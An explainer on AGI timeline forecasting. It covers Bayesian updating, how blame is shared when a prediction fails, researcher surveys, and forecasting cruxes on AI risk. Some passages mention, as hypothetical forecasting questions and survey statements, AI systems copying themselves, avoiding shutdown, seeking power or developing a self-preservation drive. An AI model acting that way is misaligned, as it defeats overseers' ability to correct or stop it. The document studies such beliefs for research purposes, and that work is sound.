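| Independent signs | Chance of the short world at first | After one sign is reversed | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 99.6% | 96.4% | 75% |
| Three | 96.4% | 75% | 25% |
| One | 75% | 25% | – |

A forecaster with one underlying reason should therefore put the expected date at 2037.5 rather than 2030, and move it to 2052.5 if that reason is wrong. When reasons overlap, a forecast is less certain and easier to change. A forecaster who mistakes one reason for five will be far too confident and give too little weight to a finding that ought to change their mind.

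### Where the blame falls when a prediction fails

Evidence rarely reverses a belief outright. More often, a prediction fails and people have to decide which of their beliefs was wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem wrote that a physicist "can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test", because every prediction also relies on other assumptions, such as those about the instruments. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended this point to all beliefs about the world, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis.

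Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, used it to explain why scientists keep a theory for decades despite contrary evidence. He described a theory as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of supporting assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists change the belt and keep the core. Lakatos thought this was sometimes justified. In his view, a series of theories makes progress if each new version adds predictions, some of which come true.

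The psychologist Samuel Gershman, in *How to never be wrong* (2018), gives two examples from astronomy of defending a theory. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, so in 1845 Le Verrier and Adams each proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Astronomers found that planet, Neptune, a year later. Le Verrier then proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. Le Verrier's reasoning was much the same both times, so a sensible defence of a theory can still turn out to be wrong.

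Gershman uses probability theory to work out how to share the blame. Let *h* be the central belief and *a* the supporting assumption. If the failure rules out only the combination of the two, and anything else would have led to the observed result, then the new probability of *h* is

*P*(*h* | failure) = *P*(*h*) × (1 − *P*(*a* | *h*)) / (1 − *P*(*a* | *h*) × *P*(*h*)).

The table applies the formula to a few starting points.

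| Central belief before the failure | Supporting assumption was 50% likely | Supporting assumption was 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Falls to 82% | Falls to 47% |
| 50% | Falls to 33% | Falls to 9% |

In the top left case, the assumption falls from 50% to 9%, so most of the blame falls on it. This follows from having had strong evidence for the central belief and weak evidence for the assumption, not from stubbornness. But repeated failures still weaken the central belief. Each failure that somebody explains by giving up a new 50% assumption halves the odds of the central belief, so four in a row lower its probability from 90% to 36%.

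Dorling shows that the success or failure of rival theories can matter even more. In the nineteenth century, Adams corrected a calculation by Laplace, and Newton's theory could then no longer fully explain why the moon seemed to be speeding up. Dorling supposes that astronomers had been 90% sure of the theory and 60% sure that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Nearly all the rival theories couldn't fully explain the moon's motion either. On his figures, confidence in Newton's theory therefore fell only to 89.7%, while confidence in the assumption about friction fell to 0.3%. If the rivals had predicted the moon's motion, confidence in Newton's theory would have dropped to 78%.

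Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Rival theories implied that they would rise, and Marx could not easily blame the failed prediction on a supporting assumption, because he needed the same assumptions to predict a revolution. If he was 90% sure of his theory and 99% sure of those assumptions, the failure should have cut his confidence in the theory to about 8%.

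These calculations don't settle every argument about blame. Gershman takes his formula from Michael Strevens, who argues in *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. Any such formula also needs starting probabilities, which two people who disagree about AGI may not share. Gershman claims only that resisting contrary evidence does not by itself prove somebody irrational, not that people reason this way in practice.

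The same applies when two sides read the same evidence and end up disagreeing more. In a 1979 experiment that Gershman describes, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original view. Later researchers showed that this can be rational for readers who suspect scientists of slanting their results, because an unwelcome study then mainly increases that suspicion. Something similar could explain why, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain, each camp grows more certain as data on AI adoption come in, since each thinks the other's favourite figures measure the wrong thing.

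### A disappointment and a demonstration

The disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025 tested the beliefs of people with short timelines. Someone whose central belief is in scaling would expect a striking new model only if OpenAI was trying to show the greatest ability that scaling could produce. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* does not share the belief in scaling, but it gives a reason to doubt that this was OpenAI's aim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in some of his communications that GPT-5 was meant to be easier to use, not to be a leap in ability, but the hype drowned this out.

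Someone who had given the assumption a 50% probability beforehand could reasonably remain 82% confident in scaling, but someone who had spent months calling GPT-5 the decisive test had in effect given it 90% or more, and should have lowered their confidence in scaling to 47% or less. METR's later measurements gave the defence some independent support, because time horizons kept growing quickly.

People with long timelines faced a similar test in May 2026, when Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they doubted the project showed agents could cheaply build complex and original software. The "single prompt" was thousands of lines long, and Google had not defined what counted as human help. It had not checked whether the agents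 copied existing code, although simple operating systems are a common student project with many public examples. Google had not released the code or the agents' logs.

Kapoor and colleagues accepted that the project added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Their objections are a good way to protect their view because someone could check them. If the logs showed that the code was original and that no human had rescued the agents, the objections would fail. If they then raised new objections of equal weight to each later demonstration, they should become less confident in their view each time, just as believers in scaling should when they repeatedly make excuses for disappointing models.

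### Mixing the two worldviews

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that anyone who combines parts of their view with parts of *AI 2027* may end up with "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because the two views rest on different accounts of how technology changes society.

Some combinations of beliefs are inconsistent, such as holding that AGI needs decades of feedback from deployment and also that it will arrive in 2028. Many others are consistent. Scott Alexander's separate estimates for the arrival of AGI and for its spread show that a person can expect AGI to arrive soon but spread slowly. A person can also expect slow economic change while believing that recursive self-improvement is within reach. Narayanan called it achievable in the lab in his July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, though he and Kapoor had written in the 2025 guide that researchers were nowhere close to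 it. He may only mean an automated search for better settings, but even if he has changed his mind, he still expects economic change to be slow.

The guide also says that readers can coherently accept its authors' economic arguments and reject their safety arguments, or the reverse. The two barely overlap, for reasons Kapoor and Narayanan explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Their case for slow effects on jobs depends on how long organisations take to change, while their case about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt it.

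Many readers accept only the economic half of the idea of AI as normal technology. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, finds that ordinary economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising pay for radiologists fit the idea. Kapoor and Narayanan say he is much more worried than they are about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* also says Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It still rejects their framework, because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

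Their claim that they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong needs a similar qualification, because a forecast can fail completely even when one or two of the beliefs behind it are right. If someone holds the opposite of all five beliefs listed earlier and timelines turn out to be short, that person will be wrong about all five only 24% of the time, and about three or four 66% of the time. Their date will be thirty years off in every case.

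Narayanan and Kapoor call the predictions about technology in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* "eerily accurate", but say that those about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. A forecast is more likely to be wrong throughout, rather than in part, when several of its conclusions share a premise. According to the guide, its economic and safety arguments both assume that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible. If that assumption is false, both sets of arguments are weakened. But if firms merely reorganise faster than expected, the safety arguments could still hold.

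### When one finding should move a forecast a long way

Two people can give the same forecast even though a single finding should change one person's much more than the other's. The forecaster with five equal beliefs gives the short world 99.6%. Another could reach the same figure with three beliefs, one of them 27 times more likely in the short world and the other two each 3 times more likely, since 27 × 3 × 3 is also 243. Reversing the strongest belief would lower the second forecaster's probability from 99.6% to 25% and move their expected date from 2030 to 2052.5. Reversing any one of the first forecaster's beliefs would not move the date by much more than a year.

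Alexander's belief in recursive self-improvement may do a lot to hold his forecast in place. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the belief most likely to do this is that AI needs feedback from deployment, because getting that feedback can add decades to the wait no matter how fast laboratory work becomes.

How far a finding moves a forecaster also depends on where they start. Someone who gives each world a substantial chance has few reasons on either side, or reasons that nearly cancel out, so one ordinary finding can take them from 75% to 25%. Debates between the most confident people on each side are therefore unlikely to produce large changes of mind.

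Finally, the result must be hard to blame on anything else. Both sides must agree in advance that the test is fair and make different predictions about it. A surprise that neither side predicted gives little reason to reject either view, as with Newton's theory and the moon. Narayanan's test of a personal assistant that works out of the box partly meets this standard because he named it beforehand, though people could still argue about how general the assistant has to be.

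His position on recursive self-improvement has become easier to test in the same way. After GPT-5's release, O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quoted him as saying that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to the usual pattern of slow change. By July 2026 he was calling it a possible exception. If he also said how quickly the economy would have to change afterwards for it to count as an exception, a single observation could change his forecast far more than another impressive model would.

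## How strongly the beliefs cluster in surveys

The bundles of beliefs described so far belong to a few people who have thought about AGI for years and argue about it in public. Surveys show that the same beliefs also go together among ordinary AI researchers, but more loosely than the public debate suggests. The survey that measured this best is more than four years old.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

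*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that gets computers to handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 480 people who completed it, the analysis covers the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion. Nearly three-quarters worked in academia, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter.

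Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. They could not choose a neutral answer, but they could call a statement ill-posed or say they knew too little. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "AGI" and "understand" undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should adopt. Michael and colleagues did not ask when AGI would arrive.

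The table shortens six of the statements. The last column shows how closely answers to each statement correlated with answers to the first, that a language model could understand language.

| Statement | Agreed | Correlation with the first statement |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text could, with enough data and compute, understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | – |
| Recent large-scale machine learning is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | +0.42 |
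| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will be enough for any important problem in NLP | 17% | +0.30 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | −0.35 |
| Some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% | −0.38 |
| Researchers should make more use of neighbouring sciences | 82% | −0.30 |

The correlations all have the signs we would expect if the beliefs come in these bundles. People who thought a language model could understand language also tended to see progress towards AGI, have more faith in scale, and see less need for linguistic structure.

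### What a correlation of 0.4 means

These figures are Spearman rank correlations. To calculate one, a statistician ranks everybody by how strongly they agree with one statement, ranks them again for the other, and measures how well the two orders match:

*ρ* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

Here *x* and *y* are a person's two ranks, *x̄* and *ȳ* are the average ranks, and people who gave the same answer share a rank. The result is +1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ranks suit this kind of survey because the step from "disagree" to "weakly disagree" may not be the same size as the step from "weakly agree" to "agree".

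If two statements each split people in half, the share who take the same side on both is (1 + *ρ*) / 2, where *ρ* is the correlation between the answers. At a correlation of 0.42, that share is 71%, compared with 50% if the answers were unrelated. On one pair of AGI questions, 74% of researchers who thought the field should make AGI a priority also thought recent work was a step towards it, compared with 37% of the rest.

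These correlations are much weaker than they would be if researchers formed two camps whose members nearly always agreed. Suppose researchers belong to two equal camps, and each member independently gives the camp's answer to each question with probability *p*. The correlation between two questions is then (2*p* − 1)². The correlations in the table run from 0.30 to 0.42 in size, and the midpoint, 0.36, implies that *p* is 0.8. Members would depart from their camp's view on one question in five, and only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, would hold all five of its positions.

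Some links are weaker still. Michael and colleagues list the twenty strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey, and the weakest is 0.28. The list does not pair the belief that scaling will solve any important problem with the belief that recent work is a step towards AGI, so their correlation can be no higher than 0.28. The statement closest to nativism was that some important problems will require strong built-in biases designed by experts, "à la universal grammar". About half the researchers agreed with it, but it does not appear in any of the twenty pairs. In this sample, a researcher's view on such built-in structure was therefore a poor predictor of their view on AGI, which fits the mixed positions of Marcus, LeCun and Sutton.

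The strongest of the twenty, at 0.43, connects the complaint about too much focus on scale with the complaint that private firms have too much influence on the field. Doubts about scale also went with concern about the carbon footprint of training large models (0.38). The clustering therefore extends to opinions that have no bearing on when AGI will arrive. (A later section considers what might produce such correlations.)

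Sampling error can't explain the main results, since with 327 people a measured correlation of 0.42 is consistent with a true one of roughly 0.33 to 0.51. Vague questions are a bigger problem because they weaken correlations. If people answered each question twice and their two answers correlated at only 0.7, a measured correlation of 0.42 would correspond to a correlation of 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.6 between the beliefs themselves. Nobody knows how consistent these answers were, so the beliefs may be more strongly correlated than the table suggests.

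### Looking for camps among all the answers

Michael and colleagues also used principal component analysis to look for groups of opinions. They turned each answer into a number from −1 for "disagree" to 1 for "agree" and added facts such as gender and type of employer, which gave 101 numbers for each person. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these numbers that varies most from person to person. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If one underlying opinion determined every answer, the first component would account for almost all the variance between people. An average component accounts for about 1%.

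| Component, as Michael and colleagues named it | Share of variance | Views with the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling Maximalism | 11.7% | Language models can understand language, and so can models that also use images or sensors; carbon footprint is not a major concern; the field does not focus too much on scale; linguistic structure is unnecessary |
| Concern about Fast Progress | 5.5% | AGI should be a priority; recent work is a step towards it; releasing easily misused systems is unethical; carbon footprint is a major concern; revolutionary change is plausible this century |

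The two AGI statements have their greatest weight in the second component. The components are uncorrelated, so how far somebody leans towards Scaling Maximalism doesn't help predict how concerned they are about fast progress. Concern about carbon has opposite signs in the two components. Seeing progress towards AGI must still be related to both, given its correlation of 0.42 with the belief that language models understand.

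It took 34 components to account for 80% of the variance. Michael and colleagues concluded that researchers "cannot be cleanly split into these camps", and that dividing them into supporters and opponents of scaling would hide much disagreement within each group.

The 11.7% figure makes the beliefs look less connected than they are, however. The survey also covered research ethics, anonymous peer review and government regulation, and nobody would expect one opinion about language models to explain answers on all of these. If a survey contained only five beliefs and every pair correlated at 0.36, the first component would account for

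(1 + 4 × 0.36) / 5 ≈ 49%

of the variance. That would be a real cluster, though half of the differences between people would still lie outside it.

Researchers also overestimated how popular the scaling view was. Michael and colleagues asked them to predict their peers' answers, and on average they expected 47% to agree that scaled-up existing techniques would be enough. Only 17% did, and this gap was the largest prediction error in the survey. The 17% figure is out of date, since the best-known language models at the time were systems such as GPT-3. Whether the correlations have changed since then is unknown.

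### Two clusters that concern danger

Field (2025) looked for clusters more recently in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale. Field then drew a network in which a line joins two answers if their correlation is at least 0.25 and has less than a 5% chance of arising by luck.

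Field found two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to expect advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. The network leaves out correlations weaker than 0.25, which makes the clusters look more separate than they are. The links it does show can still be weak, because a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in an answer (0.25²).

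Field asked when we *should* build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible". The "preference for shorter AGI timelines" in the "tool" cluster is therefore a preference and not a forecast, and someone who answers "never" may still expect AGI by 2028.

Two of the nine statements come closer to a forecast. 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Neither statement is in the network, which contains only the statements with the strongest correlations, but Field says the first correlates highly with other beliefs.

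| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Safety researchers had the most confidence in existing methods and were the least inclined to say AGI is far away, which fits the short-timeline bundle. But there were only about ten of them, and most had come through the same AI safety fellowship, so this result compares one small group with everyone else. The pattern disappears between academics and people in industry. Those in industry had slightly less confidence in existing methods but were also slightly less inclined to think AGI too far away, and both differences are too small to mean much.

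Field also tested whether reading would change participants' minds. Each participant read one of four texts: an excerpt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* or from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. They then rated the statements again. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Field takes this as support for the idea that the two worldviews are robust, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got far enough to be counted, about 22 for each text, and reading a single short excerpt is a weak test of whether people's views can change.

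### Dates that depend on the wording

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers for dates in four surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered, 15% of those invited. All had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs, each consisting of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs and then averaged the curves.

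The surveys asked about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. In 2023, respondents gave the first a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was also more than sixty years in the two earlier rounds. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it was 56 years in the latest round, from December 2024.

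Slow economic adoption cannot explain this, because both questions included instructions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates differ so much, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents had estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking of the hardest case first could well make a forecast decades later.

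Other changes in wording had large effects too. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 34 years, while the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, so the groups should have had similar views on scaling, intelligence and the missing capabilities. Yet their average dates were decades apart, so a typical respondent's date must be only loosely connected to the beliefs behind it. This is less surprising given that only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. People who write long essays about timelines have thought about it far more, and their beliefs are probably better connected.

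The gap is a difference between averages, so it does not prove that any one person gave contradictory dates. The survey design also makes it hard to compare one person's answers to different questions. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in *FAQ* (2025) that most questions went to a random 5–50% of respondents, which let AI Impacts ask more questions without making the survey too long. If two questions each go to a random quarter of 2,778 people, only about 174 people see both. If each goes to a random tenth, only about 28 people see both, which is too few to measure a correlation of 0.3 with any confidence.

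Some comparisons may still be possible, because AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers. The 2023 survey asked how likely AI doing nearly all research would be to speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, and the median answer was about even odds. Anyone could check whether the respondents who found this likely also gave earlier dates. This would be a good first test of whether the beliefs cluster because, according to the first section, the belief in recursive self-improvement shortens the timeline of *AI 2027* most.

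### Expecting AGI soon and a breakthrough first

A small survey from October 2026 put a date and one of the linked beliefs to the same people. The technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the totals:

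| When AGI arrives | Share | What it will take | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% | A fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Within two years | 24.3% | Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | Current methods are enough | 19.4% |

In the table, 68 of the 103 researchers thought that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, and 54 thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough. That makes 122 answers from 103 people, so at least 19 people must have given both, though the totals do not show which pair of answers each person gave.

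The overlap is more striking without the 23 people who thought AGI already exists, since they presumably didn't think it still needs a breakthrough. If none of them did, then at least 19 of the 45 people who expected AGI in the next five years also expected it to require a breakthrough. Some people therefore doubt current methods and still have short timelines. As the earlier section on intelligence explained, rejecting current methods adds only a few years to the forecast of somebody who expects a replacement soon.

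The share who wanted a breakthrough was also higher for more ambitious targets. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, it was 69.6% for superintelligence, which Cybernews defined as AI far better than the best human experts in many fields. With so few respondents, each of these percentages could easily be off by nine or ten points. It also isn't clear how Cybernews chose the people it contacted.

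### What a better survey would need

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel comes closest to having the right data. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and in 2026 the panel also gave dates for AGI. Its members disagree enough to make it worth comparing their answers across questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a question about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous problem in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. A comparison would show whether the first group also expects faster adoption and an earlier AGI. The panel's 2025 report gives its detailed results question by question, so it shows how far experts disagree on each point but not whether the same experts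 disagree on several.

Anyone making that comparison would have to read the questions closely. *Introducing LEAP* records a correction to how the Institute presents one well-known figure from the panel, 23% for a "rapid" scenario of AI progress by 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% of panel members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. This is a forecast of other people's opinions, and the NLP researchers were thirty points off when they predicted their colleagues' views on scaling.

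To measure the bundles, a survey would need to ask everyone for an AGI date under one stated definition, together with their views on scaling, intelligence, built-in structure, the missing capabilities and adoption. None of the surveys above did all of this. About 320 people answering every question would be enough to measure a correlation of 0.3 to within 0.1 either way, and the NLP survey had slightly more. Finding a representative sample would be harder, because researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more willing to answer. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts' team also thinks that its latest sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues the survey draws on.

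Researchers would also have to repeat the survey with the same people. A single round can show that people with more faith in scaling tend to forecast earlier dates, but not whether those who lose that faith then change their forecasts. Researchers should ask for probabilities as well as a median date, because giving up a belief can greatly raise the probability a forecaster assigns to a late arrival without changing the median, as in the example of the forecaster with five beliefs.

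## What happened when opponents searched for a decisive question

Surveys show which beliefs go together, but they seldom cover what would change people's minds. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI what would change theirs. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change the views of one or both of them. The participants argued about catastrophe, not about when AGI will arrive, so their results bear on timelines only indirectly. But the Institute measured how much each proposed crux would matter, which people debating timelines rarely do.

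### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that all eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the Institute expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group spent a median of 31. They argued on a forum and held one-to-one calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. They and the Institute's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The Institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that took ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each.

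Everyone also estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the reaction of governments and the public to GPT-4 as the reason.

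Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each side could list most of the other's best arguments. But the sceptics' summaries left out one argument, held by some of the concerned group, that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics believed instead that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

Participants in such projects often change their views only slightly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% that no one's had, and 41% that it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory. The Institute's participants had even less reason to do so, because most of the events they were forecasting would not be settled until 2030. In two months of discussion, they heard each other's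 arguments but saw hardly any of the evidence they had said would change their minds.

### Two ways to score a question

The first of the Institute's two measures, value of information, is how much one person expects to learn from an answer. Let *p* be their present forecast and *q* the chance they give to a "yes". Their forecast would become *p*₁ after a yes and *p*₀ after a no. The value of information is the expected fall in uncertainty:

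*H*(*p*) − [*q* × *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p*₀)], where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log *x* − (1 − *x*) log(1 − *x*).

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her forecast rises to 28%, and if not, it falls to 15.7%. Her uncertainty, measured as entropy with base-10 logarithms, starts at 0.2173 and would average 0.2128 after she learned the answer. The difference, 0.0045, is about 2% of what she would learn by being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which still made this a good question by the study's standards.

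Value of discrimination measures how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. Suppose Alice's forecast is 1% and Bob's is 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and to below 1% if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Either answer would nearly close their 39-point gap.

This works only because Alice and Bob disagree about how likely the growth is. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose both give the growth a 50% chance. If it happens, Alice might move to 1.9% and Bob to 70%. If it doesn't, Alice might move to 0.1% and Bob to 10%. The gap would then be either 68.1 or 9.9 points, which averages 39, the same as before. When two people agree on the chance of an event, learning whether it happened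 cannot narrow their disagreement on average, even if it changes one person's estimate a lot. The same is true of the gap between their expected dates for AGI.

### What each side wanted to know

The table gives the median results for some of the questions. The last two columns show how informative each answer would be, as a percentage of the information an oracle would provide. Every event except the first had to happen by 2030.

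| Event | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Information: concerned | Information: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% | 8.93% | 0.02% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
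| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Progress on technologies that could cause extinction | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| US growth averages over 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

(Alignment researchers work on making AI behave as people intend.)

The two sides mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about alignment, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI that had visibly tried to gain power. Answering one group's questions would often leave the other group's views unchanged.

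The question about self-copying AI was one of the few that mattered to both groups, and one of the best cruxes with an answer due by 2030. A yes would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, still 24 percentage points below the concerned group's. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

Arithmetic limits how far the sceptics could expect their forecasts to move. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance that it will later exceed 1%. Likewise, someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to seeing evidence that raises this to 50%.

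For both groups, the highest-scoring near-term question was whether people they trusted would change their minds. This question is informative but not very useful as a crux, because the answer would show that somebody found new evidence persuasive but not what the evidence was.

Near-term economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of what is coming, scored zero for the median member of both groups. A question about AI writing review articles for good journals and hit apps without help also scored zero. These results don't show that either question would be a poor crux for timelines. In the debate between Erdil and Barnett, for instance, faster growth was the event they were forecasting.

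People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. One concerned participant said that a year of 15% growth would make him less worried, because humanity would have lived through a year with very advanced AI. Rosenberg and colleagues also note that people may interpret the same question differently, so their conditional forecasts assume different events. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who already fears AI may imagine a system fighting off governments, while a sceptic imagines an incident that barely meets the definition.

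### Agreement about AGI and disagreement about its consequences

Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought AGI was likely to arrive this century. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90% that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The participants also forecast when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with as much power over people as people now have over other species. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to cause great harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The Forecasting Research Institute says it has not yet explained the gap between the sceptics' two dates.

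Much of the dispute about danger was also about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread more evenly over the whole period.

These answers reveal little about how far apart the groups were on AGI itself. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance by 2100 could have a median of 2035 or 2070, so the groups' medians could differ by decades. The study therefore can't show which findings would change a forecaster's date. It does show that a forecaster may treat AGI and the loss of human control as separate events, centuries apart. Two people with very different "timelines" may therefore agree about AGI if one is dating its arrival and the other is dating the loss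 of control.

### Whether a better question was missing

The Institute had hoped to find stronger cruxes. It warns that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question left that would settle much, because if they did, they would already disagree less. This is likely in practice, since opponents who knew their disagreement depended on one question would have investigated it. But it isn't logically necessary. Alice and Bob disagree by 39 points and have one nearly decisive question, because they disagree just as strongly about its answer.

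Several weaker questions together might still close much of the gap, even though no single question could. Suppose ten answers each closed 5% of the remaining gap. If they were independent, about 60% of the gap would be left (0.95¹⁰). If all ten were signs of the same development, people would learn most of what they could from the first answer, and nearly 95% would be left. The Institute didn't ask how the cruxes were correlated, so nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. A forecaster's five beliefs overlap in the same way, so they count for less than five independent ones would.

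Better methods can at least produce better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews in which 21 experts and three superforecasters named events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Some events depended on earlier ones, so the list formed a branching tree. The researchers turned the events into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view.

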